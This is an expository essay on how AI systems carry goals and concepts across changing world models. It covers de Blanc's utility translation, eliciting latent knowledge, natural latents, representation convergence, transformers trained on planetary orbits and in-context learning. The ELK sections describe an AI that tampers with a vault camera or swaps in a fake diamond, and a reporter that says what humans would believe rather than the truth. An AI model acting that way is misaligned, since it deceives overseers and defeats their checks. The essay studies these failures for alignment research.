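An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new model and its goal is no longer well defined. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which proposes a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, a table T gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

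De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates every new state into probabilities over the old states. The utility of a new state s is then

U_new(s) = the sum, over all old states r, of φ(r | s) × U_old(r)

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps should let the old model imitate the new one:

φ⁻¹ T_old φ ≈ T_new for every action, and A_old φ ≈ A_new

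The first condition means that translating a new state into the old model, taking the action there and translating the result back should give about the same result as taking the action in the new model. The same should hold with the two models swapped. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total KL divergence.

De Blanc's example is an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It believes the corridor has four places, then learns that there are five. The best map in ten runs of the search was:

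| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect. If the original goal had been to stand at place 2, the new place 2 would have a utility of 1 and the new place 3 about 0.5.

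The map is inaccurate in the middle of the corridor. In the new model, a step to the right from place 3 leads to place 4. Routed through the old model, the same step leads to place 4 with probability 36% and to the right end with probability 50%. The goal still carries over because it concerns an end of the corridor, which the agent can see.

### Two states that look the same

The method breaks down when a goal depends on a difference that the agent's observations don't reveal. Suppose an old model of a vault has two states, one with a real diamond and one with a perfect fake. The only action is to wait, which changes nothing, and the camera shows the same picture in both states. The real diamond has a utility of 1 and the fake 0.

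Now suppose the new model also has two states, A and B, which behave the same way. Translating A as "real" and B as "fake" reproduces every prediction exactly, for a total KL divergence of zero, and so does the reverse. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the models' structure, not on labels, so nothing favors the correct translation. A search from a random starting point would pick the wrong one half the time, and the agent would then protect the fake.

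An action that distinguishes the two states, such as a scratch test, would fix this example. But both models have to include the test, and the old model's predictions about it have to be roughly right.

The method also translates every new state into old ones, with no option to leave a question open. It would probably treat carbon-14 as carbon because the two behave almost alike. That may be the right decision, but similar behavior isn't always a good guide to value. The tables also grow quickly, since a model of 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states and a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. De Blanc, whose paper aimed to start a discussion, calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large ontologies.

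### The guarded diamond

A modern AI system may learn its model of the world through training, so there is no older, readable model to translate from. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this case, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. Another part searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the swap or tampering, but people watching the video can't see it.

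The developers could add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the developers would train the reporter on those situations and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports whether it is in the vault. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. The two agree whenever the person is right, but when a plan fools the person, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

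If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes. Even with perfect labels, the translator fits the data no better than the simulator.

### Attempts to improve the training data

Christiano and colleagues look for better training data, and for each proposal they try to construct a case in which it fails. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. If the operator exploits flaw 9 and the observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90, the observer will miss the tampering. A reporter that simulates this observer would therefore fail in training. But a reporter could pass by simulating a more careful observer who checks all 100 flaws, and it would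 still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics. But some regularities may take much less computation to learn by training a neural network than to find and explain through science that people can follow. The predictor could then keep using regularities that its human judges haven't learned.

People could also adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, even one they would never have found themselves. In the worst case, no part of this model corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People would then have excellent predictions but no way to label the data, which is the diamond maximizer's problem again.

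Christiano and colleagues remain fairly optimistic. They suggest that the right correspondence between such a model and everyday objects might "click into place" once people saw it. But they want a procedure for recognizing it, rather than just hoping that people would.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. In one world the diamond is safe, and in another a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show the same picture. A human simulator gives the same answer in both. This test is useful, but a reporter could pass it by responding to some other difference between the two worlds, such as whether anyone had touched the camera.

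### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on an agent's answers can't guarantee honesty. It defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. Suppose an evaluator is right about every case in training but would be wrong about some case outside it. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform perfectly in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator.

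One of their examples is an AI system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may instead learn to predict what the engineer would conclude. The difference appears only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem is less discouraging than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training may produce a dishonest agent, which follows almost directly from the assumption that the method is indifferent. A method with a suitable inductive bias, or one that inspects the agent's internal workings, could still succeed.

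In another respect, the theorem describes an easier situation than the real one, because it assumes that the agent and its developers use the same variables to describe the world. Friedl and colleagues note that without this assumption, it isn't even clear what an honest answer would be when a question concerns something the agent's model doesn't contain.

### Natural latents

This would be easier if every good model of the world had to contain something that corresponds to a diamond. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a concept has this property. In its setting, two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X1 and X2. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, something the agent infers but doesn't observe, such as the temperature of a gas. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent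 is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could calculate hers.

Her latent is *natural* if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given the latent. For someone who knows its value, X1 provides no further information about X2.
- Redundancy: X1 alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X2 alone.

Bob's latent only has to satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's guarantee holds for every such latent if and only if her own latent is natural.

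Suppose a box holds either an all-red deck or an all-black deck, and a dealer draws a card, puts it back, shuffles and draws again. Alice's latent is the color of the deck. Either card reveals the color, and once the color is known, the first card doesn't help predict the second. Bob may think in terms of the factory that printed the deck, but his latent has to explain why the two cards always match, so it has to determine their color. If both factories printed decks of both colors, "factory" would not satisfy mediation.

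Alice's latent must be natural because Bob can use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 is trivially independent of X2 given X1. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. By the same argument, it must be a function of X2, and together these are the redundancy condition.

Many situations have no exact natural latent. If the decks are 90% red and 90% black, a single card leaves some doubt about which deck is in the box, so redundancy fails. But if X1 and X2 are batches of 100 cards, each batch removes almost all the doubt. The theorem still holds approximately in such cases. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the majority side (the one that came up more often), then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing only the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority side in the first, compared with 1 bit for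 a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

The temperature of a gas is a more physical example, since it can be measured from any sizable part of the gas. Diamond may well be similar, because a small piece of a crystal is usually enough to identify the material. If so, people could establish that their concept of diamond is natural without looking inside an AI system, and the theorem would guarantee that the system's latents determine the concept.

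However, the guarantee depends on Alice and Bob making the same predictions about X1 and X2. They can disagree about other things, but a system that protects the vault with unfamiliar physics may disagree with people about the events that matter. The guarantee also depends on the choice of X1 and X2. If they are two camera images, and a fake looks perfect in both, then "real diamond" isn't redundant, and the guarantee covers only how the stone looks. The theorem also proves that a translation exists without giving a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

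### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell offer evidence that different learners often arrive at similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognize.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) present the best-known version of this idea for neural networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks can express more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Training also favors simple solutions. The second reason is in effect an argument for larger hypothesis classes.

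A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and Huh and colleagues compared networks by which inputs they represent as similar. For an image with a caption, they found the ten images closest to it in a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model. If two of those captions belonged to two of those images, the score was 0.2. They averaged the score over 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and found that better language models matched vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also resembled each other more.

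The highest alignment score between language and vision models was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement. Their mathematical argument also assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the underlying events, which captions clearly don't do.

### Tests with larger samples and better baselines

Large networks can get higher similarity scores than small ones even when there is no real similarity, because they represent each input with a longer list of numbers and have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured this effect by shuffling the pairs so that images no longer went with their captions, then corrected the scores. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and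 its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, but stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbor measure.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them. They see this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, but it is a much weaker claim. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks tests of similarity by strength and places the nearest-neighbor test near the bottom.

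Even the agreement about neighbors depends on the size of the collection. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption naming the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) found that the agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself didn't cause the drop. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbors instead of the nearest ten, the score between vision and language stayed stable.

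The models therefore represent broad categories similarly but organize the details differently. More detailed captions reduced the gap, but the benefit leveled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones did not match vision models more closely as their reasoning scores improved. The original trend partly continued on tests of text prediction and common sense.

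Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the captions, because different people mention different parts of the same scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) shows how to correct for this by using several captions per scene. The correction raised the measured similarity and changed the ranking of models. With single captions, a model with 22 million parameters matched a vision model better than any of the 7-billion-parameter models. After the correction, it fell behind one family of larger models on one of the two datasets. Kutlu studies how to measure convergence and takes no position on whether it is happening.

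Kutlu also describes a theorem by Balestriero and LeCun that supports the hypothesis. If the training pairs are independent observations of the same scene, networks of a certain kind learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, even when they are trained separately on different kinds of data. Like Wentworth and Lorell's result, the theorem relies on separate observations that share a common cause.

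### Shared concepts and convincing fakes

Finding that two networks have similar representations may not settle what those representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network becomes active for both diamonds and convincing fakes. It might represent "diamond" and be wrong about the fakes, or it might represent "diamond or convincing fake" and be right every time. Even if a second network has exactly the same feature, measuring the similarity between the networks can't show which reading is right. The paper suggests looking instead at how a system uses a representation in a task.

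For most purposes, defenders of convergence can reasonably reply that a shared set of broad categories may be enough to recognize nearly every diamond anyone will ever ask about. Jewelers still knew what they were selling after physicists discovered the atomic nucleus. The diamond maximizer's trouble comes partly from its rigid rule of counting type-6 atoms, and a trained system may have a far more flexible concept of diamond.

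This reply is convincing for a system that only classifies the cases it meets, but weaker for one that searches for plans, because a search can select for the rare cases where a concept fails. Suppose a reporter judges 999 of 1,000 plans correctly but wrongly approves the other one, which swaps the diamond for a fake and produces a flawless video. If the system picks the approved plan with the best-looking video, it will pick the plan with the fake diamond.

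## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

The predictor in the vault example learned its model of the world through training, not from a list of hypotheses written by a designer. Deep learning can therefore seem to avoid the limits of the earlier agents, since there is no list from which the true hypothesis could be missing.

But a neural network does have a hypothesis class. It consists of every function the network can compute under some setting of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A network with 109 million 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of about 1.7 billion possible settings, more than there are C++ programs a billion bits long. The class is too large for anyone to inspect, and its size doesn't determine which function training will find.

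### Expressible, learned and used

A law is *expressible* if some setting of the network's parameters computes it. It is *learned* if training finds such a setting. It is *used* on a new task if the network relies on it there rather than on another rule that fits the same examples. A network might be able to express Newton's law of gravity but never learn it. It could also represent the law when predicting orbits but rely on something else when predicting forces.

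Data alone can't determine which rule a network learns. Suppose a learner must label four objects 0 or 1 and has seen the labels of two. There are four ways to label the other two. If these are equally likely, any guess about the third object is right half the time, whatever method produced it. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this result. It shows that no learner does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen when performance is averaged over all possible rules.

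Learners succeed in practice because some rules are much more common in the world than others, and a good inductive bias favors the common ones. A Bayesian agent's bias is in its prior, which a designer can read. A network's bias comes from its architecture, data encoding and training procedure, so researchers usually have to infer it from what the network does.

### Accurate orbits and a false law of gravity

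Planetary orbits are a convenient test because physicists know the law behind them. The force between a planet and its star is proportional to m1 × m2 / r², where m1 and m2 are their masses and r is the distance between them.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, takes a sequence of tokens, usually pieces of text, and predicts the next one. Here the tokens represented the coordinates of planets and stars. For each coordinate, the researchers divided the range from −50 to 50 AU into 7,000 bins (one AU is the average distance from the earth to the sun). The training data contained 20 billion tokens.

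The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect. For predictions one step ahead, the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small set of new examples, to predict the force on each planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a computer to search for a short formula that fit its predictions, a method called symbolic regression. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), and three of the five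 didn't include distance.

The task was feasible. A simple method was given the true positions, velocities and masses, and it predicted forces from the two most similar known cases. The same search, applied to those predictions, found Newton's law in all five samples.

Still, the five formulas probably don't represent five laws inside the network. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and if its predictions follow no simple law, a search for short formulas can easily return a different one each time. The result is good evidence that the network did not use Newton's law on this task, but we can't infer much from it about what the network used instead.

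In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team was asking only whether AI models have made the leap from predictions to world models "so far", not whether they can. The experiment therefore tests what the network learned and used rather than what it could express.

### The inductive bias probe

One new task might be unusually hard, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a test called an inductive bias probe, which uses many small tasks. The test is easiest to follow in the board game Othello, where they trained networks on lists of moves without showing them the board.

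The researchers gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labeled sequences of moves. Then they checked how it labeled other sequences. Different sequences can lead to the same board, and a network that relied on the board would give those sequences the same label. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels.

The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The second score was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other boards, so the transformer tended to treat two boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had tiles of the wrong color but allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

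This makes sense for a network trained to predict the next move. But two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later, so a good predictor can't treat them as exactly the same. The orbit network did badly on a similar probe, giving similar answers for orbits with very different positions, velocities and masses.

A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the board. A transformer with random parameters and no training on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as well as the trained one. But when both were fine-tuned to tell which color had more tiles, the trained transformer reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%. Across all the kinds of network tested, though, those that did better on the probe also tended to do better on such tasks.

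### Bins, errors and a poor map of space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit network's failure to its design, beginning with how it represents bins. The network assigns each bin a list of numbers, which is random at the start of training. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but their lists are initially no more alike than those of bins 3,500 and 12, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbors.

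It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa's team had released and fitted the best linear relationship between its representations and the true coordinates, with an R² of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, this implies a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. The network's predictions are far more accurate, so it must recover positions in some less direct way. But a force law that depends on distance is harder to learn from such a rough map of positions.

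More data improves the map, and more bins make it worse. In small experiments with one-dimensional waves, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. In larger experiments, the benefit of more data slowed markedly.

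A network can avoid bins by taking in and predicting coordinates as ordinary numbers. But it feeds each slightly wrong prediction into the next one, and the errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried. Without noise, bins could do better with plenty of data, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had preferred them.

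### What the bins leave out

The 7,000 bins are an outcome space that people chose. Each is about 0.014 AU wide, or two million kilometers, so the moon's whole orbit around the earth could fit inside one.

The bin width affects what the network can learn about forces, because gravity shows up in how far a planet departs from a straight line. Half of the training sequences used one-week intervals. In a week, the earth departs from its previous course by about 0.0145 AU, or one bin. Jupiter departs by about a twenty-seventh of a bin, which rounding would hide in any three successive positions, so the network would have to combine many weeks of data to detect it. The other half of the sequences used six-month intervals, over which Jupiter departs by about 25 bins, so those sequences still contained the information.

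The network also has no token for a position beyond 50 AU. The simulated systems can include orbits with a semi-major axis (half the length of the ellipse) of up to 42 AU. With an eccentricity of 0.3, such an orbit would extend to 54.6 AU. The dwarf planet Eris travels out to about 97 AU. However many parameters the network has, it can't predict that Eris will be there, just as the card program can't report a red six of spades. A designer could fix this by widening the range, but wouldn't learn of the problem from a high R² on positions inside it.

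Restricting the network to a choice among bins also helps by limiting the size of its errors, because it can't predict a position outside the range the bins cover.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

After fixing the map and the growing errors, Liu and colleagues varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use. They then tested how well a linear probe, a simple straight-line formula, could read various physical quantities from the network's internal calculations:

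| Context length | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long context, the network seemed to predict orbits as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it. With a context of only two positions, it represented the force that Newton used to calculate how a planet's motion changes from moment to moment. So context length, which engineers usually choose for other reasons, determined which physics the network learned.

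The longer context also gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A designer who judged networks only by prediction error would therefore choose Kepler's description over Newton's.

Kepler's description is accurate in this setting. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of planets on one another and generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse. Newton's law also covers planets that disturb each other, but this advantage didn't help in predicting the training data. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the paper, Liu concludes that "world models are not unique" and suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where fitting ellipses fails.

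*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which more data of the same kind could never reveal the law. In the example, one force weakens with the square of the distance, while another grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. If the two are equally strong at a distance of 1, an object can follow the same circle at that distance under either law, so no number of recordings of that circle would distinguish them.

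A new experiment would help distinguish the two laws. If the object starts at rest at a distance of 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted distances differ by about 0.14. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.1, one such experiment identifies the right law about 75% of the time, and ten together do so more than 98% of the time.

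A context of two also worked because Liu and colleagues gave the sun the same mass in every orbit and used a single time step, so two positions were enough to determine the next. In Vafa's simulations, the star's mass ranged from half to five times that of the sun. Two positions can't determine an unknown mass, so a network would need at least three. The abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* claims that without such inductive biases the law is "impossible to learn". The experiments show that the biases help a great deal, but not that every other network or dataset would fail.

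### What a failed probe shows

Researchers disagree about whether bad behavior on a test shows that a network has no world model. The strongest counterexample concerns an earlier test in which Vafa and others trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. The street map they reconstructed from the networks' outputs was full of impossible streets, and they concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

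Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a largely accurate map inside one of these networks. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal state, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. The network also used this map to choose its moves. When they changed the represented position to an intersection next to the destination, the network chose, in at least one trial, the move that would complete the trip from the new position for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

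The errors came from how the network stored the map. It packed 4,516 intersections into overlapping patterns, and on long, unusual routes the signal for the taxi's true position became weak. The pattern for another intersection could then dominate and produce an illegal turn. Intersections with the same legal moves had similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups still produced legal turns. This offers another reading of the Othello result, since a network could group boards by their legal moves and still represent each board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier evidence that an Othello transformer represents the board and that editing this representation changes its moves.

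However, Beckmann and colleagues studied a network doing the task it was trained for, whereas the inductive bias probe tests what a network relies on when it learns a new task. A network could have a good map and still not use it for the new task. The taxi result shows that outputs alone can't establish that a world model is missing, but it doesn't show that the orbit network had one.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) argues for judging a network by its internal workings, because a table listing the right answer for every tic-tac-toe game would predict perfectly without modeling anything. It also requires that the world model be easier to read from the network's internals than from its input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) similarly proposes comparing every probe score with what simple inputs already predict and with the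 best score the full input allows.

These standards matter for Liu and colleagues' result. Because their sun never changes, the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input. A flexible enough probe could therefore calculate the force from the input alone. Their linear probes are too simple for that, and the difference between 0.999 and 0.9 is informative, but the probes don't show that the network uses the force. A better test would change the network's representation of the force and check whether the predicted path bends as Newton's law requires. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that probes can find only quantities that researchers think to look for. If a network had learned an unfamiliar but correct theory of orbits, probes for force and for ellipses could both miss it.

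### Later experiments with added physics

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the orbit experiment with the same bins and a transformer of about the same size, but only 100,000 simulated systems. They fine-tuned the transformer on 25 force measurements per orbit and compared the direction of its predicted forces with the true direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. The ordinary network scored 0.34, while a version that predicted positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its representation of each body changes over time scored 0.54.

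That is an improvement, but a score of 0.54 still corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees. The direction should be the easy part, since gravity always pulls the planet straight toward its star. The comparison also rests on one training run. In a separate test, training the network to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut its average squared error in position from 1.08 to 0.14, although the ordinary network's results varied widely between runs.

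*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a more precise match with a different architecture that was given velocities as well as positions. Under Kepler's third law, an orbit's frequency is proportional to its semi-major axis to the power −1.5. The frequencies in the network's internal representation gave an exponent of −1.4991. This is again one of Kepler's regularities rather than a force law, and researchers knew to check for it.

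Language models can propose explicit laws because they have read about physics. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 models a planet's path and ten values of the force on it, without saying what the values were. Most of the models' predictions for other points were poor. In a later test from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a language model studied a simulated world where gravity weakens in proportion to distance instead of distance squared, and a constant force pushes everything north. The model found the altered law of gravity but missed the constant force. It was writing its law as a computer program, so it could have included that force by adding one term.

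## Language models and what their training data left out

Training might give a language model something close to a list of hypotheses, even though nobody writes one for it. If a model can recognize only the tasks and situations in its training data, those data act as its hypothesis class. The model would then be unable to consider anything the data left out, just as the card program could not consider a deck with eight aces.

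### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. In the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?", both examples fit two tasks, naming the capital and naming the largest city, so Washington and New York are both reasonable answers. If the examples are instead Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul, only the largest-city task fits.

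*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses this illustration and tests the effect with countries and their sports. A large Qwen model answered about 20% of the questions correctly when given eight ambiguous examples, and 60% when given eight examples that pointed to a single rule.

In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that language models roughly follow Bayes' rule, with each example in a prompt shifting probability among the possible tasks. In their account, training gives a model a prior over the tasks in its data, and the examples indicate which of those tasks it faces. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, count this among the most influential views of in-context learning. Taken literally, the account implies that a task missing from the training data has a prior of zero, so no number of examples could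 teach it.

### Regression tasks the model never saw

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with tasks simple enough to calculate what a Bayesian would predict. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. A prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and a result:

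y = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + w8 × x8 + random noise

The model has to predict the next y. The researchers picked a fixed number of weight lists at random and trained a transformer on about 128 million prompts made from them. They then tested it on new lists picked the same way.

The transformer was compared with two Bayesian predictors. One assigns probability only to the weight lists used in training. The other assigns probability to every possible list, using a bell-shaped prior centered on zero, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

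A version with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks had weights of 0.5 and 1, but the true weight is 2. In every example x is 1 and the noise happens to be zero, so y is 2. At the experiment's noise level, each example favors a weight of 1 over 0.5 by a factor of about 12. After four examples, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so the first predictor puts nearly all its probability on the closest listed hypothesis, as in Berk's theorem, and predicts 1 when the answer is 2. Ridge regression estimates 1.88 after four examples and 1.97 after 16.

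With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to beat that predictor on new tasks. The effect of training on more prompts about the same tasks changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More prompts made the transformer more like the first predictor below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, where it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does.

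A Bayesian whose hypotheses were the training tasks would never do this. The transformer even had a higher training error than that Bayesian would have had.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was just blurring the lists together because it couldn't store so many precisely. They gave the first predictor a blurred version of each training task, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. Capacity does matter, though, because making a small transformer wider or deeper raised the number of tasks it needed before it generalized.

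The paper's title calls this learning "non-Bayesian", but ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a wider prior. The transformer in effect replaced a list of training tasks with the family they came from, all weighted sums of eight numbers. The experiment shows that a model can handle tasks that weren't on the list, but because the new tasks came from the same family, it doesn't show whether a model can handle tasks outside that family.

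### How wide the training tasks must be

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, made the test harder by leaving out a whole region of tasks. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training used only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, a region called a spherical cap. On a globe, a 30° cap around the North Pole covers everything north of 60° latitude.

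The researchers trained 12 transformers on caps of a sphere, from 15° to 180°, which is the whole sphere. When the cap was narrower than about 120°, the transformer did well inside it and worse outside. From about 120° on, or about 135° when the examples were noisy, it did about equally well in every direction, including the one opposite the center of the cap. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap can't do this, since it can at best settle on the direction in the cap that is closest to the true one.

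The missing region is smaller than these angles make it sound. A 120° cap leaves out a quarter of the surface of a globe, but only about 6% of all directions in ten dimensions. A 135° cap in ten dimensions leaves out less than 1%. So the transformers mastered the whole space only when training covered nearly all of it. Still, the missing tasks were up to 60° away from anything in training. Even a transformer trained on a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of directions, had some ability outside that cap.

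Narrow training also had an advantage. With only a few examples in the prompt, transformers trained on narrow caps did better on tasks inside the cap than ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about the direction. Azizian and Hasan describe a related trade-off. If more of the training tasks are extreme, a model identifies unusual tasks more reliably but needs more training data to generalize well. They conclude from the experiments of Goddard and colleagues and two other groups that in-context learning generalizes only to a limited extent to tasks unlike those in training.

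### New tasks built from familiar steps

A model may also be able to perform an unfamiliar task as a series of familiar ones. Tong and colleagues start from the Bayesian view, under which the model cannot select such a task as a whole. But if every step has a positive prior, the model can identify and carry out each step separately.

One example is a model that has practiced adding numbers of up to six digits and now has to add two seven-digit numbers, 4,567,891 and 2,345,678. It could set aside the last digits and add 456,789 and 234,567 to get 691,356. Multiplying by 10 gives 6,913,560, and adding the last digits, 1 and 8, gives 6,913,569.

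Tong and colleagues prove that a chain's error is at most the sum of the errors of its steps. If each of ten steps fails 1% of the time, the chain fails at most 10% of the time. A single unreliable step can ruin the result. In their experiment, a plan that required seven-digit additions did worse than having the model answer directly.

The theory assumes someone has already supplied the plan. With 100 familiar operations, there are 10^20 possible ten-step chains, so a model may never find the right plan even if it could carry it out.

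### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A model's training cut-off date is the date its training data end. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, a day before its release. The model's cut-off date was in 2024, and its replies rejected the claim that the year was 2025.

According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles, images and search results. It replied that they were AI-generated fakes and described the supposed giveaways. Karpathy then realized he had left its Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found that the headlines were real and accepted that it was 2025.

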